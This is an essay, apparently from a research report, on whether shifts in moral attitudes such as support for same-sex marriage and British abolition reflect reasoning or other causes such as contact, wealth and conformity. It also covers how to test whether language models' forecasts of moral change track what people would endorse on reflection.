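*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on why individuals changed their minds. Lee and Mutz surveyed the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016, and compared each person only with that person's own earlier answers. This removes the influence of fixed traits, such as upbringing.

People who went from having no gay friends or relatives to having some became about 20 percentage points more likely to support full marriage rights. Those who attended church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or got more education also became more supportive. But most people's circumstances hardly changed. The share who knew someone gay rose only seven points, from 64 to 71 percent, and multiplying that by the 20-point effect gives a rise of about 1.5 points in national support.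 Together, the measured causes explain about 4 points of a 13-point rise, or roughly 30 percent.

Lee and Mutz also looked for the influence of leaders and laws. They found no larger shift among groups that might have had a particular reason to change their views: Democrats and Black Americans, because President Obama supported same-sex marriage; Catholics, because Pope Francis had taken a softer tone; and residents of states that had recently legalized it. This counts against Kiley and Vaisey's suggestion that the change in leaders' positions explains why gay rights were exceptional, but doesn't refute it, because the comparison would miss an influence that reached every group equally. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite other studies in which legalization made residents more accepting.

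Knowing someone gay is hard to classify as a reason for changing one's mind. A person who believed that gay couples can't sustain a loving relationship learns something relevant if a nephew's marriage lasts ten years, but another person may change their view only to avoid offending the nephew. In a 2013 Pew poll described in The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, about a third of those who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. A quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open or having thought about it more. These answers are the closest thing to direct testimony of reflection, but people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

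### Security, wealth and contraception

Inglehart's claim that security loosens moral norms rests on a theory of post-materialism, in which people's values depend on how safe they felt growing up. Those who grew up with hunger or war give priority to order and economic security, which Inglehart calls materialist values. Those who could take survival for granted care more about autonomy and self-expression. In 1970, surveys in six West European countries found that materialists outnumbered post-materialists 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older. Inglehart reports in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* that post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those born after the Second World War.

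Inglehart predicted in 1971 that values would shift as the younger group replaced the older one. More than 35 years later, he concluded that this had happened, citing differences between cohorts, differences between rich and poor countries, and the trends themselves. The prediction is one of the few successful long-range forecasts in this field, although Inglehart evaluated it himself.

The success is little evidence about reflection, because the theory doesn't require people to consider any argument. Inglehart says older theories of modernization overemphasize how development changes people's thinking, and he adds its direct effect on how secure they feel. The theory also allows for reversals. Replying to a critic in *After Postmaterialism*, Inglehart insisted that the shift depends on rising security and isn't automatic. We wouldn't conclude that reflection favors intolerance if a generation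 turned against gay rights because it grew up in hard times, so we shouldn't conclude that reflection favors tolerance if growing up in good times makes a generation more supportive.

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a cause that involves even less reflection. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he argues that modern values are mainly a return to those of the small, egalitarian bands humans lived in before farming. He says farming required people to accept hierarchy and strict norms, but now that we are rich and safe, we can go back to what feels natural. In an earlier post, *Forage vs Farm Future*, he forecast that attitudes will keep moving in roughly the same direction if we keep getting richer.

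To test the idea, Hanson asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to judge whether each change went toward forager or farmer ways. Of the changes the models could classify, 37 percent went toward forager ways in 1400–1726, 59 percent in 1726–1826, 65 percent in 1826–1926 and 89 percent in 1926–2026.

The pattern fits the thesis, but the test is weak. The same models chose the changes and judged them, and they were trained on much the same text. A reader commenting on *Toward-Forager Predictions* also points out that the test has no base rate. If the models would call most changes of any kind "toward forager", the 89 percent figure does little to support the thesis. In that post, Hanson lists 22 trends the thesis predicts for the next century, then sets aside seven, including lower fertility and less religion, because growing wealth,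 education or global connection would predict them equally well. Excluding them makes the test fairer, but the overlap also shows how hard it is to separate the thesis from other explanations.

Morris (2015), in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, gives a related account in which a society's values adapt to how it gets its energy. *Why are the Danes so Individualistic?* describes a narrower argument by the economist Ester Boserup. She argued that ploughing needs upper-body strength, so men in plough-using societies worked the fields while women worked at home, and beliefs about women's proper role followed. In 2013 Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that a history of plough use is still associated with less equal views of men and women. If Boserup is right, a forecaster could predict some of the moral disagreement between societies from the farming tools they used in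 the past.

Contraception is a less clear-cut case. In *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner argue that parents and churches condemned premarital sex partly because a pregnancy could ruin a young woman's prospects, and had less reason to do so as contraception reduced that risk. People who relaxed the rule on these grounds were responding to a relevant fact, so the change was reasonable. But their underlying principle, that one shouldn't risk ruining a life, may not have changed, since a well-informed person could have applied it to condemn premarital sex in 1900 and still held it while approving of premarital sex in 2000.

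### Social pressure

Some people may change only what they are willing to say. Researchers can check this with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. Nobody has to reveal their view on the sensitive statement, but the difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with it.

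The results for gay rights are mixed. Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk (2016), in *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?*, found no sign that people were overstating their support. Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Ericson (2017) used a similar method on an online sample and found that considerably more people objected to having an openly gay manager than would say so directly. Perhaps by then people could openly oppose same-sex marriage but felt awkward about objecting to a gay colleague.

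A list experiment can detect insincere answers, but not sincere ones that people adopted to fit in. Someone who sincerely came to support same-sex marriage because all their friends did would give the same answer in private as in public.

### The long case of British abolition

In 1780 Britain was the leading slave-trading nation, and hardly anyone was campaigning to end the trade. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions against it, with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. Historians still disagree about what caused these changes.

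Individual cases provide good evidence for the account that stresses argument. One of the clearest examples of reflection is Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge student who in 1785 entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, but what he read for the essay horrified him, and he gave much of his life to abolition. The evidence he then collected from sailors and slave ships changed other people's minds.

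Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the slave trade largely because its sugar colonies were in decline and its industrialists preferred free trade. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies' trade was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Falling profits therefore seem a poor explanation, although economic change could have influenced opinion in other ways.

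Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) starts from a problem for the first account. Many educated people in Britain already thought slavery was wrong by the 1760s, but almost none of them did anything about it. Brown argues that the American Revolution led people to act. Colonists demanded liberty while owning slaves, their British critics called them hypocrites, and the colonists replied that Britain ran the slave trade. Slavery became a test of which side deserved respect. After Britain lost the war, opposing the trade was a way to restore the nation's reputation. It also helped the campaign's organizers, including Evangelicals who wanted religion to have more influence on public life. Brown uses "moral capital" to mean the credit that campaigners could gain and then use for other aims.

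If the American colonies had stayed in the British Empire, the slaveholders of Virginia and Jamaica would have formed one much stronger lobby, and the campaign might have come later or failed. Drawing on Brown, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning history could easily have gone otherwise. Slavery had existed in most agricultural civilizations and was still profitable, so he thinks the modern world could have kept it. The Netherlands, which was also rich and commercial, never had a mass campaign and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

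The strongest evidence against contingency is that other places were also moving toward abolition. Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. But many reformers in these places read the same books and wrote to each other, so the cases are not independent. Enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong, and their resistance also mattered, especially the revolution in Saint-Domingue from 1791 and the Jamaican rising of 1831–32.

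Politics affected the timing even at the end. In 1806 abolitionists got Parliament to ban much of the slave trade by presenting the measure as a way to weaken France in wartime, and the full ban followed a year later. Someone in 1780 could have concluded from the arguments alone that slavery was indefensible, but to forecast a ban by 1807 they would also have had to foresee Britain's defeat in America, a long war with France and the abolitionists' tactics in Parliament.

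### Whether argument drives change

According to moral argument theory, the main rival to these non-reflective accounts, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty push opinion in a consistent direction. The theory's forecasts have done reasonably well. If it is right, one might hope that public opinion slowly moves toward the views people would reach on reflection.

But the theory doesn't require the arguments to be sound. Strimling and colleagues assume that people sometimes change their minds when an argument "resonates" with them, which depends on what kind of argument it is. An appeal to harm counts as one even if the harm is imaginary. The Massachusetts society that called segregating "feeble-minded" women "humane" made such an appeal, based on false claims about heredity.

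In the theory, reflection plays an even smaller part among conservatives, because their equation doesn't include the size of the argument advantage. An opinion's share among conservatives moves toward its share in the whole population, as it would if each conservative occasionally copied the view of a random person.

Strimling and colleagues accept that other things influence moral judgments, including intuition, but doubt that intuition would push a whole population in any particular direction. That may be true of intuition alone, but Inglehart's theory describes a cause that does push in one direction for as long as security keeps rising. Strimling and colleagues open their paper with another such cause. Unmarried couples in Stockholm began living together in the mid-1800s, and historians have linked this to the rising cost of getting married.

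### Causes that make reflection possible

Wealth and education may be wrongly classed as non-reflective causes, because both can help people reflect. A person who isn't afraid of going hungry has more time to think about other people's rights, and schooling can teach someone to notice a bad argument. Thomas Haskell's *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985) argues that the market contributed to abolition in a similar way. Long-distance trade, in this account, taught people to keep promises and to consider the remote effects of their actions, so distant suffering came to seem like something they could prevent. Even the foragers Hanson describes settled disputes by talking until they agreed. On this view, wealth and education explain when people reflected, but their conclusions depended on the reasons they found.

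The reply is plausible, but it needs evidence for any particular change. In Lee and Mutz's data, the estimated chance of supporting full marriage rights is 22 percent for someone with less than a high school education and 46 percent for someone with a bachelor's degree. The difference could come from learning to reason, or from spending four years among people who already support same-sex marriage. Eugenics courses were once popular in American colleges, which is a reason for caution, because education then exposed students to a fashionable error along with the skills that might have detected it.

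Education may change opinion by enabling reflection, or only by passing on the views of the educated. If it enables reflection, educated people should abandon a popular view sooner than others when its factual basis collapses. If it only passes on views, they should keep the view until their peers drop it. A tester could check which happens by using surveys taken before and after a well-publicized scientific finding that undercuts a popular view.

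### Classing a case

A tester can use the following procedure to class each moral change, preferably before seeing any forecasts and with two people judging separately.

1. Divide the change into cohort replacement and change within cohorts, so that it is clear whose views need explaining.
2. List the possible causes and check their timing. Opinion should have moved after the cause appeared, and moved more where the cause was stronger.
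3. Estimate how many points each cause explains, with a range, and record how much remains unexplained.
4. Ask of each cause whether it gave people relevant reasons, and whether it would have pushed them the same way if those reasons had been bad. Causes that pass both checks count as reflective. Those that clearly fail count as non-reflective, and the rest as unclear.
5. Check whether people gave the new answer in private as well as in public, and whether it lasted once any pressure had eased.
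6. Add up the points. Class the change as mainly reflective if reflective causes explain more than half of it even when every unclear or unexplained point counts against them. Class it as mainly non-reflective if non-reflective causes pass the same test. Otherwise, class it as undetermined.

The rise in support for same-sex marriage between 2008 and 2016 counts as undetermined. Even if contact, education and declining religiosity all worked through reflection, they explain only 4 of the 13 points, and nobody knows what caused the other 9. For British abolition, nobody can estimate how much each cause contributed. The tester could still split the case into two questions, classing the timing of the 1807 ban as mainly non-reflective and leaving the growth of antislavery opinion undetermined.

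Many of the best-known moral changes will probably end up in the undetermined class. A tester can still use them to score forecasts of public opinion, but should report the results for each class separately. A forecaster who does well only on the mainly non-reflective changes has shown skill at predicting things like prosperity and politics.

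## Asking people whether they endorse the change afterwards

When the causes of a moral change are unclear, a tester could ask the people who changed their minds whether they now approve of the change. If they do, it would count as reflective. Someone who opposed same-sex marriage in 2005 and supports it now has held both views, so their verdict seems worth more than that of someone who has held only one. John Stuart Mill used a similar idea to rank pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both prefer.

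Mill's judges have to know both sides. People who have changed their minds often don't, because they misremember what they used to think.

### Remembering the view one gave up

*Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes an experiment that the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973. They asked high school students for their opinions on social issues, including busing children between schools to integrate them racially. A week or two later, they put the students into small discussion groups whose members all supported busing or all opposed it. Each group also included a student who was secretly working for the researchers and used prepared arguments to argue for the other side. Opponents of busing became much more favorable to it, and most supporters turned against it.

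Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. The former opponents remembered being much more favorable to busing than they had been, and the former supporters remembered, on average, being against it. According to a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, no student reported that the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

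The comparison group's memories were accurate, which rules out ordinary forgetting. But the students who changed their minds did so within a single session, and a view given up slowly over years might be easier to remember.

Gregory Markus's 1986 study suggests that people don't reliably remember their earlier views. Markus used a panel that began in 1965 with 1,669 high school seniors and their parents. Interviewers recorded the panel's views on subjects such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also asked what people had thought in 1973. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) reports that these views were fairly stable, but that people still overestimated how stable they had been. On nearly every question, the recalled answers followed people's 1982 views more closely than their actual 1973 answers.

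Lowenthal and Loewenstein also cite a 1980 study by Richard Niemi and colleagues, in which interviewers asked the same Americans about their party loyalty in 1972 and again in 1976. About 22 percent gave a different answer the second time, and 91 percent of them said they had not changed. Of the people whose answer stayed the same, 96 percent correctly said they had not changed.

| | Said they had changed | Said they had not |
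|---|---|---|
| Gave a different answer in 1976 | 20 | 200 |
| Gave the same answer in 1976 | 31 | 749 |

A tester who looked for converts by asking people whether they had changed would find 51, but 31 of them had given the same answer both times. The tester would also miss 200 of the 220 people whose answers differed.

Some of those 200 may have been right about themselves. Panel studies by Kiley and Vaisey showed that many changes of answer between two interviews reflect passing moods or mistakes. That explanation doesn't work for the busing experiment, where students' views moved in whichever direction the researchers had chosen for them.

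The psychologist Michael Ross explains these errors by proposing that people don't usually retrieve an old opinion when asked about it. In his account, they start from what they think now and adjust it according to their theory of how opinions change. Most people believe that opinions hardly change, so they adjust too little. Other theories lead people to adjust too much. The parents in Markus's panel thought their own views had changed more than their children thought theirs had, perhaps because many people expect to grow more conservative with age, although the difference between the two groups wasn't significant. A tester therefore can't correct the memories by adding a fixed amount.

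### Misjudging how everyone else changed

The tester could avoid relying on personal memories by asking people whether they approve of how their society has changed, but respondents would need to know how it has changed.

In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) tested whether Americans know how public attitudes have changed. The main study used 51 survey questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. Each of the 943 people in a representative sample saw 20 of the questions and estimated how Americans had answered in the earliest and latest years each question was asked. The average estimate of the change was too large on 57 percent of the questions, too small on 20 percent, and in the wrong direction on another 20 percent. For instance, people thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, although it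 had fallen. Adam Mastroianni describes the research informally in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*.

Older people, who had lived through more of the changes, were no more accurate than younger ones. This matters because the endorsement test relies on people who lived through the change. A second study found that people exaggerated how far opinion had moved in a liberal direction, most of all on the issues they saw as most political.

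Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, dispute the conclusion that people have little idea how public opinion has changed. They reanalyzed Mastroianni and Dana's data together with two other studies, covering 2,236 people in all. In each of the three studies, the correlation between the average perceived change on each issue and the actual change was 0.71 or 0.72. When individuals guessed that opinion had moved, they got the direction right 70 percent of the time.

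Both sides can be right, because if everyone thought each change was twice as large as it was, the correlation would be perfect and nearly every estimate would be wrong. People evidently know roughly which opinions moved most, which is enough to ask them whether they endorse the famous changes. But three guesses in ten got the direction wrong, and people who guessed wrong would have had the opposite change in mind if asked whether they approved of "the change".

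Mastroianni and Dana also found that a trend in opinion can affect what people approve of. They asked participants to imagine that half of Americans wanted to ban the death penalty. Participants thought Congress would be more justified in banning it if support for a ban had risen from 33 to 50 percent than if it had fallen from 67 to 50 percent. The question was about what Congress may do, not whether executions are wrong. Still, if people give a view some credit just because it is gaining support, they will tend to approve of whatever change has just happened.

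The two kinds of error also reinforce each other. People who underestimate how much they have changed, and overestimate how much everyone else has, will think the country came to share a view they had always held. They will approve of the change, but without comparing an old view of their own with a new one.

### Approving of each change and regretting the whole

People don't always say they approve of moral change, though. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people's morals had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, most respondents said morals had got worse. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. Yet when pollsters asked Americans about particular groups, 59 percent said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 percent said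 the same about gay people. People could therefore appear to approve or disapprove of the same half-century depending on whether a tester asks about one issue or about morals in general.

Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that the general decline is an illusion. They examined how 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020 answered 107 other questions about morality at the time, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in the answers. They suggest that people perceive a decline because they hear mostly bad news about the present, while their bad memories of the past fade.

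Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that most of these questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, and that a large change over time may account for only a small percentage of the variation in answers. A simple calculation supports the second objection. If the share of people who trust others falls steadily from 45 to 30 percent, the year explains only about 0.8 percent of the variation, because people differ so much within any year. Trust in the United States fell by about that much over 50 years. The claim that nothing got worse is therefore weaker than it looks.

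When people think the decline began matters more for the endorsement test. Transparent Replications' *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024) asked 533 Americans aged 18 to 69 how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at five points in time. Participants rated people lower today than when the participants turned 20, and lower when they turned 20 than around the year they were born. They saw no difference between their birth year and 20 or 40 years before it. The original study found the same pattern.

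A 65-year-old and a 25-year-old can't both be right that moral decline began when they were born. Astral Codex Ten suggests that each generation absorbs the standards of its youth and then watches society stop trying to meet them. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality means chastity, churchgoing and hard work. Mastroianni and Gilbert's questions about present-day morality cover none of these. On this account, people are reporting a real change but judging it by the standards they happened to grow up with, so their judgments are no more useful to the tester than if the decline were an illusion.

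### Meeting the abandoned view

Perhaps people would judge a change more carefully if they first heard from someone who held the old view. Yakura and colleagues come closest to testing this in a preregistered experiment with 240 adults in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned 121 people to talkie, the model trained on pre-1930 text, and 119 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants talked freely with their model, then tried to predict how it would judge four morally contested situations. They had up to three attempts at each situation, with feedback, and afterwards talked freely with the model again.

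Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The table shows the average rating for people today minus the average rating for people 100 years ago, so a negative number means that participants saw a decline.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | −0.80 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

Talking with talkie removed the perceived decline, almost entirely because participants lowered their opinion of the past. Their average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while their rating of people today hardly changed. They also agreed more strongly than the GPT-5.5 group, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, that the interaction had changed how they saw the past and present. The groups differed by only 0.25 points on whether it had made them reconsider their own values, which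 could easily be chance.

In written comments, participants often said that their core values hadn't changed but that they were more aware of how much moral judgments depend on time and place. One wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". Their values may have stayed the same because they were right to reject talkie's statements about women and race, or it could equally be because people judge any earlier period by the standards of their own period. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

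The study is also only indirect evidence about people who have changed their minds. No participant was an adult in 1930. Yakura and colleagues asked participants whether they had reconsidered their values, but did not measure their moral views before and after. Participants knew which kind of model they were talking to and answered within minutes of finishing the conversation. Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's modern twin as the comparison and asking again after a delay.

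### Why approval is nearly automatic

Better memory would solve only part of the problem. If you believe that same-sex marriage should be legal, you also believe that everyone who came to support it, including you, reached the right answer. Someone who went from support to opposition will be just as satisfied with their change. The same thing happened in the busing experiment, where researchers pushed students in opposite directions and all of them were content with their new views.

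The philosopher L. A. Paul gives an extreme example in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose all your friends have become vampires and tell you that it is wonderful, but that you can't appreciate it until you become one. They have lived both ways, as Mill required, but becoming a vampire may have changed what they value, so their recommendation is weak evidence about whether you should join them.

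Suppose that 95 percent of people who change their minds through reflection approve of the change afterwards, as do 90 percent of people who change their minds without reflection. If a tester initially thinks the two kinds of change are equally likely, learning that someone approves should raise the tester's probability of a reflective change from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

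Asking people how they changed their minds is more useful than asking about the view they now hold. Someone can say without contradiction, "I think I'm right about this, but I only came round because my friends did." That answer is evidence that the change didn't come from reflection, and people have little reason to invent it. Saying that good arguments persuaded them is weaker evidence of reflection, because it is flattering.

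### Designs that would tell us more

A panel survey can let people compare their current view with a record of their earlier one, instead of relying on memory. Interviewers would ask people for their view and, in their own words, their reasons for it. Years later, they would first record each person's current view, then show them their earlier answer and reasons and ask what, if anything, was wrong with that answer or those reasons. The tester should select people who gave both the earlier and the current answer in at least two interviews each, to avoid asking someone to explain an answer they gave by mistake.

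Showing people their old answers could itself change their views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some participants' answers to political questions to show the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their views then moved toward the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among those who had explained the reasons for the position falsely attributed to them. A panel should therefore show the earlier answers to a random half of the converts and compare the two halves' later views. Even then, people can read their old reasons without feeling how convincing they once were.

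The tester should also interview people who changed their minds in each direction. A panel covering the past 20 years would probably include both kinds for same-sex marriage, because Republican support has fallen steeply since 2022. If 90 percent of each group approve of their own change, we can't use approval to tell which change was reflective. The tester should interview each person at least three times, because people who regret a change often reverse it, and comparing only their first and last answers would count them as never having changed. A difference in approval between the groups would still be ambiguous, because people are more easily content with a change that most of their friends have also made.

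The most demanding design measures people's approval of their own change of view before and after they read the best case for the view they abandoned. People who still hold that view should write the case or confirm that it is fair, and a comparison group should read something unrelated. The invented numbers below show the share of converts who approve at each stage.

| Direction of change | At first | After seeing their old answer and reasons | After hearing the best case for the old view |
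|---|---|---|---|
| Toward acceptance | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| Toward opposition | 92% | 80% | 55% |

The two groups look alike at first but end up 27 points apart, which is some evidence that the change toward acceptance stands up better to scrutiny. But one argument may have been better written, and people who don't change their minds may be stubborn rather than thoughtful. To check for stubbornness, the tester could give some participants a deliberately bad argument for the old view. Thoughtful people should respond more to the good argument than to the bad one, while stubborn people should ignore both.

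All three designs need people who have held both views. For many moral changes there are few such people, and everyone who changed their mind about abolishing slavery in the era of abolition is dead. Kranjac and Wagmiller attributed 17 points of the 47-point rise in acceptance of same-sex relations to cohort replacement. In that part of the change, older Americans died without changing their minds, and many of the younger ones who replaced them never held the old view.

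## Deciding whether forecasting skill shows skill at predicting reflection

People who changed their minds can't reliably tell us whether reflection changed them, so anyone who treats a model's forecasts as evidence about reflection has to argue for the connection. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model forecasts moral change better than the baselines, without leakage.
2. The changes it forecast moved toward what people would endorse on reflection.
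3. The model succeeded by tracking what people would endorse on reflection, and not by following trends or social causes.
4. The skill carries over to questions that have no trend to follow.

If all four premises are true, we could ask the model about a new moral question and treat its answer as evidence of what people would conclude after careful thought. But someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four only a 24 percent chance.

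A backtest can establish only the first premise. Leakage and the shortage of independent cases make even that difficult, but these are practical problems that enough patience would solve. The other three premises need a different kind of support.

### Whether history moves toward what people would endorse

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that moral change has gone in the right direction. He defines liberalism broadly, as treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Attitudes to slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage and colonial rule have all become more liberal in this sense, over centuries and in nearly every country. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct, and that people have a fallible ability to recognize moral truths by reasoning,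 much as they do in mathematics.

He also explains how this could work when most people absorb the values around them. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbors. They notice some, but not all, of their society's errors and campaign against them. They tend to reason better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so they often win, and the next generation of reformers starts from the values they established. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted that much, others could extend toleration further.

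Huemer is defending moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, but his mechanism would also provide the link the backtest needs between history and idealized endorsement. If reasoning leads people toward moral truth, people who reasoned better should get closer to it. The philosopher Michael Smith made the link explicit in 1994, claiming that because moral argument "tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows", we have reason to expect that fully rational people would agree (quoted in Hassan 2019, *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*).

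Eugenics fits Huemer's mechanism badly. He finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction, but compulsory sterilization spread through the United States for decades after 1907. Its supporters included many of the professors and writers who, on his account, should have been the first to see the error. Huemer could reply that this was a temporary setback in a trend lasting centuries. That may save his theory, but it makes it much less useful for backtesting, because a temporary setback can last the whole ten or forty years that a backtest covers.

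Hassan's own objection is that people can come to agree for "arational" reasons, which have nothing to do with the merits of an argument. They may give in to a skilled speaker or be afraid to contradict the majority. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert whatever they thought of the doctrine. Tastes can also converge without anyone discovering a truth, as when people around the world wear the same brands of sneakers. Hassan concludes that anyone who cites moral convergence has to show from the historical record that good arguments produced it. He also says that the mere possibility of other explanations undermines the inference to moral truth. That goes too far if we treat convergence as evidence, since an explanation that is possible but unlikely weakens the inference only slightly.

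Huemer argues that it would be a great coincidence if unrelated causes had pushed opinion on so many issues in the same direction. But the causes may be related, since campaigners borrowed arguments from each other and countries copied each other's laws. Robin Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* also proposes wealth as a common cause. Richer countries have more liberal values, countries become more liberal as they get richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a jump in liberal values. Moral learning doesn't explain the differences between countries, because people who know each other's views should learn from each other across borders.

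Hanson adds that a rational learner's opinions shouldn't follow a steady trend, because anyone who could foresee where the evidence was leading should already have changed their mind. This is less convincing for a whole population, because a sound argument may take decades to reach everyone, and the share of people who accept it can rise steadily in the meantime.

Some debunking explanations threaten moral realism more than the claim about reflection. Cofnas attributes the liberal trend to self-interest and to prosperity, which makes it easier to empathize with others, and argues that neither process tracks moral truth. But idealized endorsement depends only on what people would approve of after careful thought, and they might well approve of a society that serves their interests and makes it easier to care about strangers. Arvan (2021) replies to Cofnas in *From Rational Self-Interest to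 Liberalism* that convergence through self-interest could still support a form of realism in which moral truths depend on people's attitudes.

MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent and that slavery could have lasted into the modern world. If he is right, people might still have rejected slavery on reflection, so history could have gone against what they would have endorsed. The match between history and reflection on abolition would then be partly luck, and a poor reason to expect a match on the next issue.

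Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's theory is more useful to a tester because it covers moral decline as well as progress. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2018) call moral concern for outsiders a "luxury good". In their view, people evolved to exclude outsiders when they detected threats such as disease, attack or competition for resources, so concern for outsiders spreads widely only where life is fairly safe. It shrinks when danger returns, or when leaders persuade people that it has. Nazi Germany, for example, instructed schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". In his review of the book, Allan Gibbard describes the expected result as "tendencies to progress in some periods and regress in others". Buchanan and Powell say that the recent trend toward inclusion is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

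They also think reflection plays a real part in moral change, because people in favorable conditions can examine and revise their norms. On this account, a tester has to check whether conditions in each period allowed people to reflect. Their account also includes one kind of change that moves away from reflection. If a backlash depends on a false belief that outsiders are dangerous, people who knew the facts would presumably not join it.

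Without such an argument, a tester is only assuming that later views are better. *ProgressGym* calls its score on PG-Predict a "measure of progress", but the score measures only closeness to the values of later centuries. If values got worse in some century, an algorithm that predicted the decline would still score well.

Holden Karnofsky's blog post *Future-Proof Ethics* distinguishes decisions that "I will later approve of, after I've done more thinking and learning" from decisions that future generations won't find abhorrent. A reader commenting on the sequel, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, pointed out that even your future self may be a poor guide, because that person might have been brainwashed.

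### Whether the model tracks reflection

Suppose that reflection did lead Americans to accept interracial marriage. A model that only extended the trend would still have forecast the change correctly, without any information about the reasons for it. A defender of the argument could answer that beating the trend forecast requires more information, most obviously about the reasons on each side, but information about the social causes of a change would also help.

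A tester could try to separate these explanations by describing two invented societies to the model. Both would have the same past opinion percentages, wealth and political leaders, but in one of them, scientists have just refuted the main factual claim behind a popular moral view, and few people have heard about it yet. A model that can predict the results of reflection should answer the idealizing prompt differently for the two societies but give nearly the same forecast for the following year. Passing would show that the model can use reasons when someone points them out, but not that it used them in its historical forecasts.

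The philosopher John Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* shows how much of the study of future values could be done without making any claim about reflection. It proposes a systematic study of how human values might change. It separates how they will change from how they should, and allows for research on either question. The aim is to map possible futures and plan for them, not to make precise forecasts. Danaher compares the descriptive work to that of a historian of science, who can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, without believing in it. People who are sure that today's values are correct also have a reason to do this work, because they may want to protect those values from change.

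Danaher also warns that publishing a forecast can make it come true. If people read a trusted model's forecast of what they would conclude after careful thought, some might adopt that view because of the forecast, and the next survey would appear to confirm the prediction.

### Questions with no trend to follow

People would most want a model's help on questions that nobody has polled, including practices that hardly anyone has thought to question. Danaher suggests, for example, taking current values to their logical extreme and imagining caring about all sentient life equally. A model that had learned only from trends would have very little data to extrapolate from on a question like that.

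The defender's best reply is that reasoning skills are often general, so someone who can tell which arguments survive scrutiny on divorce can probably do so on other subjects. That may be true, but Kim and Lee's results are a reason for caution. Their model predicted the share of people who agree much less accurately on questions it had never seen answered.

A tester could simulate a new question by withholding all past results for an old one, along with the answers to related questions. For example, a model with a cutoff just before the General Social Survey first asked about same-sex marriage would have to predict the first result and the direction of change without earlier results to extrapolate from. The test requires either a model trained only on text from before the cutoff or a control for leakage of later information. The simulation would still be only partial, because newspapers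 and churches had already been discussing homosexuality for years.

### Forecasting values under better conditions

Ghenis tries to avoid assuming that later values are better. Ghenis would ask what people would value if they had material abundance, good information, time to deliberate and no political manipulation, rather than what they will value in 2050. Ghenis uses income as a rough guide to the effect of abundance. In the GSS, 67 percent of Americans in the top quarter by income accept same-sex relations, compared with 43 percent in the bottom quarter. Ghenis treats this 24-point gap as "headroom", meaning how far values could move as everyone gets richer.

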